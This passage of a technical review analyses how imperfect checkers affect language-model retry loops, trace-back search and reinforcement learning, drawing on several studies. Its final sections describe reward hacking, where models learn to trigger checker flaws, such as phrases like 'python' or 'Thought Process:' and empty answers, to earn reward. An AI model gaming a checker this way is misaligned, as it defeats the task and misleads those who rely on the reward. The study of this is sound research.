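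Accuracy can stop falling because the long-run factor is exactly 1 when m lies between 1/a and 1/(1 − f), which is between 1.8 and 5 in the example. A wrong-path state gets at most m attempts, and the checker accepts each with probability 1 − f. If m(1 − f) is at most 1, each wrong state leads on average to at most one more wrong state, and such a line of states eventually dies out. On the right path, m × a must be at least 1, or the correct line would die out too. At either end of the range, accuracy can still fall slowly towards zero even though the factor approaches 1.

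The condition on m and the need for a long problem both come from the cap on attempts at the first state. The program that Yu and colleagues ran has no such cap, since the first state has no earlier step to undo. Without the cap, and with a large enough total budget, trace-back beats plain retries on any problem of two or more steps exactly when f > α. When f = α, rejections carry no information about which path the process is on, R(n) equals W(n), and the formulas reduce to the plain loop's accuracy, qⁿ. Accuracy rises with f, so it is above qⁿ when f > α and below it when f < α.

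### False rejects that help

After the false accept in the multiplication example, the step from 37 × 20 + 128 to 37 × 0 + 868 is correct arithmetic. Someone who judges steps one at a time would therefore count its rejection as a false reject. But in trace-back search, this rejection raises accuracy because it brings the process closer to undoing the earlier error.

The effect can be large. Suppose every step proposed on a wrong path is valid in this local sense, and a test set contains equal numbers of valid steps from right and wrong paths. With e₋ = 30% on the right path, the measured false-reject rate is 25% when f = 0.2 and 55% when f = 0.8. The second checker looks much worse on this measure, but with m = 4 it raises ten-step accuracy from 48% to 77%.

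The gain requires extra rejections on wrong paths only, which a checker that compares only neighbouring states cannot provide. If the generator also makes new mistakes equally often on correct and wrong paths, f equals α, and making the checker reject more valid steps everywhere lowers accuracy. Multiplication is roughly like this, whereas in Sudoku a wrong digit can later produce a visible conflict.

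Predicting the accuracy of trace-back search therefore requires labeling whether each step is on the right path, as well as whether the step itself is valid. α is the fraction of right-path steps that the checker rejects, and f is the fraction of wrong-path steps that it rejects, whether or not those steps are locally valid.

### Why errors on the right path still hurt

With f fixed, raising e₋ or e₊ lowers accuracy in trace-back search as well. In the example with f = 0.8 and m = 4, adding ten percentage points to e₋ lowers ten-step accuracy from 77% to 69%, and adding ten points to e₊ instead lowers it to 70%.

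The accept-minus-reject test shows why. After the checker accepts a correct step, the process either reaches an answer or undoes the step, which leaves it in the same state as a rejection would. Accepting the step is therefore better if the answers reached from it are more likely to be correct than those reached after a rejection.

Answers reached before the process traces back past a right-path state are at least as likely to be correct as those reached afterwards, because an answer's chance of being correct never falls as fewer steps remain. Let P(n) be the share of answers that are correct among those reached from a right-path state with n steps left, before the process traces back past that state. To reach an answer, the process must accept a step that it does not later undo. If this step is correct, the answer is correct with probability P(n − 1), and if the step is wrong, so is the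 answer. P(n) is therefore P(n − 1) multiplied by a probability, so it cannot exceed P(n − 1). After a rejection, any answer must come from a new attempt at the same state or an earlier one, with at least n steps left, so its chance of being correct is at most P(n).

Accepting a wrong step cannot help either, because the process then ends in a wrong answer or undoes the step and returns to where a rejection would have left it. The same is true of every step on a wrong path, so a higher f never lowers accuracy.

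### How many attempts to allow before undoing a step

A small m makes the process abandon wrong paths quickly, but also right ones. On a one-step problem there is no earlier step to undo, so the cap can only cause failures. With m = 2, the process gives up on 16% of one-step problems (0.4²), and accuracy is 78% instead of 93%.

The table uses f = 0.8 and the same checker as before. The last two columns show the accuracy and the average number of proposals for ten steps if the first state has no cap.

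| Attempts per state, m | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 10 steps, no cap at first state | Proposals, no cap at first state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 0.3% | 0% | 90% | about 700 |
| 2 | 78% | 41% | 34% | 88% | 32 |
| 4 | 91% | 77% | 76% | 81% | 24 |
| 8 | 93% | 59% | 8% | 59% | 26 |
| Plain retries | 93% | 50% | 3% | 50% | 25 |

With a cap at the first state, m = 2 is less accurate than plain retries on problems with fewer than 15 steps, while m = 4 is more accurate on problems with three or more. Yu and colleagues suggest using a small m while many steps remain and a larger one near the end of the run.

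Without that cap, a smaller m gives higher accuracy but can take far more proposals. At m = 1, any rejection sends the process back to the beginning, one step at a time, so it needs ten acceptances in a row. At m = 4, trace-back needs slightly fewer proposals than plain retries. A plain loop that has gone wrong averages five attempts for each further step it gets accepted, all of them wasted.

As with plain retries, going back helps less if the generator tends to repeat its errors.

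*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search? (2026)* analyses exhaustive search, which works through the branches of a tree and never returns to one it has abandoned, so a rejection is permanent. If the checker checks k states on the only path to a solution and wrongly rejects a share e₋ of such states, the path survives with probability (1 − e₋)ᵏ, which is 37% at e₋ = 1% and k = 100. Wrongly continuing from a dead end adds only the time needed to search that branch, so false accepts do no lasting harm if there is enough time. In a plain retry loop, by contrast, false rejects only add time.

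### Searching with unreliable answers

The idea of backing up after inconsistent answers is older than language models. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) studied how to find a number's place in a sorted list when each comparison may be wrong, but is right with at least some fixed probability above one half, independently of the others.

Ordinary binary search halves the list at each step, so a single wrong comparison sends it into the wrong half for good. One remedy is to repeat every comparison and take a majority vote. Searching a list of N numbers takes about log₂N steps, all of which must be right, so the number of repetitions per step has to grow with N, though only slowly.

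Feige and colleagues avoid this growth by treating the search as a walk on a tree in which each node stands for an interval of the list. At each node, the algorithm first compares the number with both ends of the interval. If either comparison places the number outside the interval, the algorithm returns to the parent node. Otherwise, it compares the number with the middle of the interval and moves to the half indicated by the result.

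Repeating each comparison a fixed number of times makes every move go towards the right place with probability at least 2/3. The walk then gains an average of at least a third of a level per move, so searching a list of a million numbers, about 20 levels deep, takes an average of about 60 moves or fewer. Below each final position, the tree has a chain of copies of that position, and the walk continues down the chain while the answers agree. A few wrong answers only move it back up the chain. The total number of comparisons grows as log(N/Q), where N is the length of the list and Q is the permitted chance of failure. No method can beat this by more than a constant factor.

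Testing the interval's ends works like a checker with a high f and a low α, because it examines the current state and not just the last move. A false alarm also does less damage than in capped trace-back search, since the walk can go straight back down. *Noisy (Binary) Searching (2021)* gives a sharper bound for a method that keeps a probability for each possible position and updates them all after each answer. If 10% of answers are wrong, the main term of its bound is about 38 comparisons for a million numbers.

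Feige and colleagues also describe a case where faults can help. If every operation fails with the same known probability, the errors can serve as random coin flips, and some problems take fewer queries with random choices than without. The benefit disappears if an adversary can choose how often each operation fails, because the adversary can set the failure rate to zero and remove the randomness.

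### Backing up at random

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar walk to language models. Its checker gives each partial answer a score instead of accepting or rejecting it. When final answers are simply right or wrong, an ideal score equals the chance that the model would finish correctly from there. The process is also meant to produce each correct answer in proportion to how often the model would write it, which is more demanding than finding one correct answer.

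With ideal scores, a method that only moves forward achieves this by choosing each next step with probability proportional to the model's own probability times the score. But small errors in the scores can add up. Rohatgi and colleagues consider strings of the letters a, b and c, in which any string without a c is correct. If the checker overrates every partial string ending in a by 10%, the forward method chooses the letter a 52% of the time instead of 50%. Over hundreds of letters, its strings contain noticeably too many a's.

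In a second example, each score comes one step late, so it shows whether the previous step was good, not the one the process is choosing. This gives the forward method no guidance, but it is useful to a process that can go back.

Their algorithm, VGB, is a random walk that can move forward or back by one step. Half the time it stays where it is. Otherwise, it chooses between going back and each possible next step in proportion to their weights. The weight for going back is the current score, and the weight for a next step is the model's probability for that step times the score after it. Suppose the current score is 0.4 and there are two equally likely next steps with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Going back has a weight of 0.4 and the next steps have weights of 0.3 and 0.1, so half of the moves go back. If both next steps scored only 0.1, the 0.4 would look too high, and 80% of the moves would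 go back.

In the long run, the walk crosses each link between a partial answer and its extension equally often in both directions. How often it visits a finished answer therefore depends only on the model's probability for that answer and on its final score. Errors in the scores of partial answers cancel out, so they affect how long the walk takes but not how often it visits one finished answer relative to another.

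The main theorem requires every intermediate score to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the ideal one, and every final score to be exact. For an answer of length H, the number of moves needed then grows at most as H²(1 + ε)⁴, apart from logarithmic terms, so intermediate scores off by a factor of two can raise the bound 16-fold. The walk may also stop at an unfinished answer. Rerunning it until it finishes brings the total to about H³, whereas retrying whole answers can take time exponential in H.

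The theorem does not cover a checker that makes false rejects by giving a score of zero to partial answers that could still succeed. Such a score is wrong by an infinite factor, and the walk would never enter that branch. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result for scores that are accurate only on average and for inexact final scores. It guarantees that the walk gives most of the desired answers a reasonable share of their proper probability, but the proportions may be wrong.

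In their experiments, VGB usually took more computation than the forward method. When a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB had 24% lower error in the distribution of test-case lengths, with about the same variety of test cases. On a synthetic task with delayed information, like the second example, VGB found correct answers in less time. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets (2026)* extends the method to continuous outputs such as images. It also finds that, under its assumptions, checker errors can slow the walk down but leave the target distribution unchanged.

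### Wrongly flagged steps in a model's own search

Reasoning models often search without a separate program to undo steps. They write an attempt, criticise it and try again, with the failed attempts still in their context. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) models this as a series of rounds. In each round the model writes a solution and, if the solution is wrong, flags one step as invalid. Each flag divides the odds of choosing that step again by a fixed factor. The search ends when the model writes a correct solution, so the analysis assumes that a correct final answer is always recognised.

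Suppose the model chooses the correct next step 10% of the time and a wrong one 90% of the time, and each flag divides the flagged step's odds by nine. One flag on the wrong step makes the two equally likely, and a second raises the chance of the correct step to 90%. If the model then wrongly flags the correct step, its chance falls back to 50%, but one more flag on the wrong step restores it to 90%.

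Wolf and colleagues prove that if the model flags the earliest error often enough, the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the number of options per step. Independent attempts can take exponentially many rounds. If the model wrongly flags each correct step at most d times, a wrong step needs at most d extra flags to become as unlikely as the correct one, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to d. They call these wrong flags "false positives", but here they are false rejects.

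The guarantee limits the number of wrong flags, not their rate, so a checker that wrongly flags a fixed share of correct steps could exceed any given d in a long enough search.

Flags that come too late can do more harm. If the model flags only steps in the second half of an n-step solution until it has ruled all of them out, the chance of a correct first step can stay the same for 2^(n/2) rounds, or about a thousand rounds for 20 steps. For shorter delays, the bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the delay. With three options per step and flags up to five steps late, the bound's main term is 364 times as large as with no delay.

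The theory also assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has already flagged. Wolf and colleagues examined three small DeepSeek-R1 models' failed solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. When the models always chose their most likely next word, 44–83% of the failed solutions included a return to a step the model had already rejected, compared with 28–48% when they sampled randomly. The largest model had the lowest share in both cases.

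## Comparing the predictions with experiments, before and after training

Yu and colleagues tested their theory on very small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. They trained these models from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku, where a program can judge every step, so they could measure e₊ and e₋ as well as accuracy. On hard problems, checking usually raised accuracy, but by far less than the retry formula predicts, and it lowered one multiplication model's accuracy by eight points.

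### How the models learned to check

Each model first learned to propose steps by imitating 32,000 worked multiplications or 36,000 worked Sudokus. It then proposed steps of its own, a program labelled them as correct or wrong, and the model learned to predict the labels. The same network therefore both generates and checks steps. Some models give a single verdict on each step, while others give a verdict on every elementary calculation or every cell of the grid and reject the step if any verdict is negative.

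The results below are for hard problems within the range the models trained on: multiplications in which the larger number has six to eight digits, and Sudokus with 36 to 53 blank cells. The process checked at most 64 steps per problem and then continued without checks. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once and report no error bars, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

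Learning to check improved the proposals. With checks switched off, the multiplication model with 4 million parameters (4M) solved 37.3% of hard problems before it learned to give single verdicts and 56.9% afterwards. The 1M model rose from 2.0% to 52.7%, while the 16M model hardly changed. Extra training alone doesn't explain this, because a 1M model that learned detailed checks got the same number of extra passes through the data and reached only 2.2%. To isolate the effect of checking, the comparisons below use the same trained model with checks on and off.

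### Predicted and measured accuracy

The retry formula needs the number of steps n, which Yu and colleagues do not report. However, unchecked accuracy should be μⁿ and retry accuracy qⁿ, so n cancels out:

predicted retry accuracy = (unchecked accuracy)^(ln q / ln μ).

For the 16M multiplication model with single verdicts, μ is 79.6%, e₊ is 1.4% and e₋ is 13.9%. These give q = 99.6% and an exponent of 0.018, so the predicted accuracy is 0.652^0.018, or 99%. The measured accuracy was 76.7%. The table gives the same comparison for six models.

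| Model | e₊ | e₋ | Unchecked | Retries, predicted | Retries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 1M, single verdict | 3.8% | 37.6% | 52.7% | 96% | 44.6% |
| Multiplication, 1M, detailed | 0.9% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 95% | 4.8% |
| Multiplication, 4M, single verdict | 2.4% | 23.6% | 56.9% | 98% | 62.2% |
| Multiplication, 16M, single verdict | 1.4% | 13.9% | 65.2% | 99% | 76.7% |
| Sudoku, 4M, detailed | 17.3% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 54% | 16.9% |
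| Sudoku, 16M, detailed | 15.4% | 0.1% | 46.9% | 89% | 57.9% |

In every row, the two error rates sum to far less than 100%, so the theory predicts that checking will help. It did in five of the six. The exception is the 1M multiplication model with single verdicts, which lost 8.1 points although its error rates sum to only 41%. The formula greatly overestimates the gains in every row. The overestimate is largest for the 1M model with detailed checks, which stayed below 5% accuracy even though its checker was among the most accurate in the table.

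The reported μ doesn't quite fit the unchecked accuracy. With μ = 79.6%, an unchecked accuracy of 65.2% implies fewer than two steps per problem, but numbers of this size usually take several. One possible reason is that the reported μ includes retries at states where the model struggles. This discrepancy hardly affects the prediction. If every problem took five steps, the unchecked accuracy would imply a μ of about 92%, and the formula would still predict 99%.

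### Why retries gained so little

The 64-step budget would have been ample if the formula's assumptions had held. At the measured rates, the 16M model should need about 1.5 attempts per step and the 1M model about 1.9. The budget runs out only if the process gets stuck at states where the chance of acceptance is much lower than average.

Two features of the set-up make this likely. A model often repeats its own errors, so retries are not independent. The checker also ran at temperature 0, so if it rejects a correct step once, it will reject that step on every later attempt. The model can get past this by proposing a different correct step, for example by removing another digit first, but it may keep returning to the rejected one.

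Getting stuck also makes a false accept more likely, because the model makes more attempts. For the 1M model, each attempt has a 0.7% chance of producing a wrong step that the checker accepts. If the checker rejects every correct step the model proposes at some state, 60 attempts there have a 35% chance of ending in a false accept.

A comparison of two probabilities explains why the same problem hurt the 1M model but not the larger ones. Let R be the chance that a step ends up correct after the checker rejects its first proposal. Without a checker, the process would have kept that proposal, and its chance of being correct is the fraction of rejected proposals that are correct. Checking therefore helps exactly when R is above that fraction.

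| Multiplication model, single verdict | Share of rejected steps that were correct | R predicted by the formula | R implied by measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 63% | 98.6% | 54% |
| 4M | 46% | 99.1% | 53% |
| 16M | 35% | 99.6% | 59% |

All three models recovered from a rejection only a little more than half the time. The 1M model lost accuracy because it rejected so many correct steps. With five steps per problem, the estimates of R rise to 68%, 72% and 76%, and the shares rise to 74%, 67% and 61%. The 1M model is still the only one that falls below its threshold.

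Checking can lower accuracy even when e₋ + e₊ is below 1, as in the earlier example in which μ dropped after a rejection. Yu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that checking helps when e₋ is small enough, and this condition fits these results better than the condition on the sum.

### Where trace-back helped

Trace-back search with four attempts per state raised the accuracy of the 4M Sudoku model with detailed checks from 16.9% to 45.7%, compared with 5.2% without checks. The 16M model's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 70.7%. With single verdicts, the 4M and 16M Sudoku models gained 7.0 and 1.7 points. In multiplication, all six models did worse with trace-back than with plain retries. For example, the 4M model with single verdicts fell from 62.2% to 53.0%, below its accuracy without checks.

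This difference between the tasks agrees with the theory, which predicts that trace-back helps only if the checker rejects steps more often on wrong paths (f) than on the right path (α). Wrong digits in Sudoku can later produce visible conflicts, but errors in multiplication do not. At a Sudoku dead end where the checker rejects every proposal, a plain retry loop keeps trying until the budget runs out, while trace-back leaves after four attempts.

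For the 4M Sudoku model, the error rates from the retry runs give an α of 29%, so f would have to be above 29%. Yu and colleagues did not measure f, so their results support the direction of the prediction but cannot test the trace-back formula.

The measured Sudoku error rates may also be too low. The oracle that measured them may have applied only the rules of the game, as the program that labelled the training steps does. If so, it counted wrong guesses as correct steps, and the true e₊ would be higher. This could explain part of the gap between the predicted 54% and the measured 16.9%.

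### What reinforcement learning changed

Yu and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model wrote a group of eight solutions. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and training made the model more likely to repeat solutions that scored above the group's average. Although the reward didn't depend on the model's own checks, training changed both the proposals and the verdicts because the model writes both.

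| Model | e₊ | e₋ | Unchecked accuracy | Accuracy with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 1M, single verdict | 3.8 → 20.3% | 37.6 → 20.0% | 52.7 → 50.0% | 44.6 → 44.0% |
| Multiplication, 4M, single verdict | 2.4 → 55.5% | 23.6 → 1.8% | 56.9 → 73.6% | 62.2 → 77.0% |
| Multiplication, 16M, single verdict | 1.4 → 9.3% | 13.9 → 1.1% | 65.2 → 75.2% | 76.7 → 81.1% |
| Multiplication, 16M, detailed | 2.5 → 25.2% | 7.0 → 3.1% | 65.9 → 76.3% | 76.4 → 77.8% |
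| Sudoku, 4M, detailed | 17.3 → 12.8% | 0.2 → 1.8% | 5.2 → 5.6% | 16.9 → 24.7% |

The 4M multiplication model shows the largest shift. Its checker went from accepting almost no wrong steps to accepting more than half of them, and accuracy with retries rose by 14.8 points. But accuracy without checking rose by 16.7 points, so better proposals account for the whole improvement. The gain from checking fell from 5.3 points to 3.4.

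The common measures give conflicting results on whether this checker got better. Its J fell from 0.74 to 0.43 and its Λ from 32 to 1.8, but its overall error rate improved from 19% to 7%. The error rate improved because false rejects had been the checker's most common mistake and wrong proposals became rarer as μ rose from 77.6% to 89.9%.

Assuming independent retries, the formula predicts that with the new proposals, accuracy would fall from 99% with the old checker to 84% with the new one. The measured recovery rate, R = 53%, implies that the change improved accuracy instead. At that rate, a false reject on a first attempt lowers the chance of a correct step by 47 points, and a false accept lowers it by 53. Correct proposals were about 3.5 times as common as wrong ones, so lowering e₋ by a point helped about three times as much as lowering e₊ by the same amount. If retries were independent,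 lowering e₊ would have helped about 32 times as much as lowering e₋.

As a rough guide, if R stays at 53%, the change in error rates adds 1.5 points of accuracy per step at the old μ and about 6 at the new one. This agrees with an explanation from Yu and colleagues that better proposals make a lenient checker more rewarding. They add that a model can learn to accept more steps by adjusting only a few parameters, but that learning to tell right from wrong more reliably is harder.

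The same shift occurred in most of the other models. e₋ fell by more than five points in 25 tests, and e₊ rose in 20 of them. The 4M Sudoku model had almost no false rejects to remove, and its e₊ fell slightly. It is also the only model in the table for which checking added more accuracy after training than before.

Little of the improvement carried over to problems harder than those in training. On hard problems within the training range, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by at least three percentage points in 24 of 42 comparisons. On problems beyond that range, it raised accuracy by at least one point in only 8 of 42. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, the 4M model's e₊ rose from 7.5% to 67.5%, while its accuracy with retries rose from 1.8% to 2.7%.

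### When a model stops using its checker

Yu and colleagues also trained models that could choose whether to check a step. In a controlled test with the 4M multiplication model, they replaced the model's own verdicts with correct ones, then added random errors at fixed rates. When e₊ and e₋ were both 10%, the model was checking 59.8% of its steps after 25 rounds of training. When e₋ was 40% and e₊ was still 10%, it stopped checking steps.

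Both checkers meet the condition e₋ + e₊ < 1, so both should have improved accuracy if the process had enough attempts. The added errors were random, so a correct step that was rejected could pass on its next attempt. Repeated verdicts on the same step therefore cannot explain the result. Yu and colleagues attribute it to rejections, which lengthen solutions that have to fit within a limited budget. They tested only two values of e₋ and did not vary e₊, so the experiment does not show which error discourages checking more.

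How often a model checks also depends on how varied its proposals are. When Yu and colleagues trained the 4M model at a temperature of 1.25, it learned to check often, especially on long numbers. When they trained it at a temperature of 1, where retries are more likely to repeat the same step, it rarely checked.

Large reasoning models often recheck their own work. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied four such models on competition mathematics and found that about 85–95% of their rechecks only confirmed earlier work. Skipping a recheck when similar past cases suggested it was unnecessary shortened solutions by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy.

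A checker can have a high confirmation rate without being lenient. If 95% of intermediate results are correct, a perfect checker confirms 95% of them. The confirmations that Long and colleagues counted can also include errors the model missed, so their figures are not enough to calculate e₊ or e₋.

### When the verdict is the reward

The experiments above used the true answers for training. When no reliable answer key exists, the checker's verdict often serves as the reward. This changes which checker is better, because a retry loop discards rejected answers, while training uses them as well, by making the model less likely to produce them.

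Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect for GRPO. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − e₋ and a wrong one earns e₊, so the difference between them is J. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation σ, which leaves a difference of J/σ. If p is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, then in the simplest version of their model it changes at the rate

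−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Here σ² = s(1 − s), and s is the share of all answers that the checker accepts.

If J is positive, training makes wrong answers rarer. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if it is negative, wrong answers become dominant. In theory, as long as J is positive, the checker's errors affect only how fast the model learns.

A model therefore learns faster in most cases with the lenient checker of the earlier sections (J = 0.75) than with the strict one (J = 0.45), though the strict checker was better in a retry loop with unlimited attempts. At μ = 0.8, J/σ is 1.9 for the lenient checker and 0.9 for the strict one, so learning starts about twice as fast with the lenient checker.

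Discarding half of the lenient checker's acceptances at random does not change the accuracy of a retry loop, but it halves J and, at μ = 0.8, slows learning to about 40% of its former speed.

Training speed depends on both J and σ, and both vary with the error rates. When correct answers are rare, a strict checker accepts very little, so σ is small and each acceptance has a large effect. According to the equation, the model trains faster with the strict checker than with the lenient one if fewer than about 4% of its answers are correct.

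Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python problems. They used unit tests as the checker and changed some of its verdicts at random. Each result is an average over five training runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

| J | e₊ | e₋ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
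| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results fit the prediction about the sign of J, and accuracy rises with the size of J. They do not show that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps. When training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as is common in practice, the theory predicts a lasting loss of accuracy, and the final accuracy also depends on J.

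Of the two checkers with J = 0.3, the one that never accepted a wrong answer did better. Rad and colleagues relate this to a result about the late stage of training, but that result implies that a checker with no false rejects should do better, and here it did worse. The σ in their equation explains the difference better. At 12.8% accuracy, J/σ is 1.6 for the checker that only makes false rejects and 0.7 for the one that only makes false accepts, so learning should start out more than twice as fast with the first.

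*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes a larger grid of error rates, also with unit tests as the reward. The best average reward during training was 0.896 with the strict checker's exact rates. With e₋ at 5%, it was 0.906 at e₊ = 15% and 0.905 at e₊ = 30%, the two settings closest to the lenient checker. This agrees with the ranking by J, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence, because each cell comes from one random seed and the cell with both rates at only 5% scored 0.892, lower than the strict checker.

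### Real tests that accept wrong programs

The errors in these experiments were random, but a real test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined how much this matters, preregistering the main questions and criteria. Two groups of training runs both used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and the same 250 MBPP programming tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task.

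After 400 training steps, the group with the stricter tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the new tasks. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.74 points, so the study rules out a loss as large as its preset margin of 1.5 points. During training, however, the group with the original, leaky tests earned 8.37 points more reward, so those tests overstated the model's progress but did not measurably harm what it learned.

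Rad and colleagues' theory predicts this for a checker with a clearly positive J. Zhang's figures imply that the original tests accepted about a fifth of the programs that failed the extra tests, close to the lenient checker's e₊ of 20%. The theory also predicts that false accepts become rarer over time, but their share of rewarded programs declined in only one of three model families and stayed about the same in the other two. Runs of 800 steps in two of the families also showed no growth, although a moderate rise in one of them could have gone undetected.

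J differs greatly between tasks, which an average doesn't show. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and labeled a task leaky if some of its programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On leaky tasks, 46% of the rewarded programs were false accepts, compared with 2% on the others. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false accept, so the reward favored only programs that failed the extra tests.

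Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false accepts in the main experiment and found that 48% of the programs contained genuine errors, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The rest had been counted as wrong for reasons that included faulty extra tests and time limits. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, which suggests that training did not teach the models to exploit gaps in the checker. The models were small and the runs short, so a stronger or longer-trained model could still learn to do so.

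### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

According to *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of checker errors in training, how often a checker errs matters less than whether its errors follow a pattern. Errors that fall at random mainly make training take longer, but errors that the model can learn to cause are more dangerous because training changes their frequency.

For example, suppose a checker has an e₋ of 5% and accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase. If 1% of the model's wrong answers contain the phrase and the checker accepts no other wrong answers, e₊ is 1% and J is 0.94. Training rewards the phrase, so the model uses it more. Once every wrong answer contains it, e₊ is 100% and J is −0.05. In a retry loop, the model does not learn from the verdicts, so e₊ would stay at 1%.

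In one of the reviewed studies, Egashira and colleagues built such a flaw into an arithmetic checker. When the checker accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in clean training. A similar flaw for answers opening with "Certainly" held accuracy at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it did not earn enough reward.

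The generic opening phrases that some model judges accept as answers can have the same effect. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model against such a judge, 94% of its outputs were eventually just the words "Thought Process:". In experiments by Li and colleagues, 5 of 10 runs on a mathematics benchmark collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Measuring J before training would not show how far e₊ can rise.

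Even with random errors, J does not always predict the outcome. Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was higher, at 0.4. In another study, random rewards (J = 0) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems.

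More accurate verdicts do not guarantee much better training either. *Checking the Checkers* reports that xVerify, a trained model, judges answers far more accurately than the rule-based checker Math-Verify, but replacing Math-Verify with xVerify as the reward improved the model being trained by only 0.8 points.

Researchers also disagree about which measure to use. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* recommends high precision, according to the review, while Rad and colleagues recommend a high J. In their result at J = 0.3, the checker with fewer false accepts did better, which gives some support for using precision when J is equal. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.
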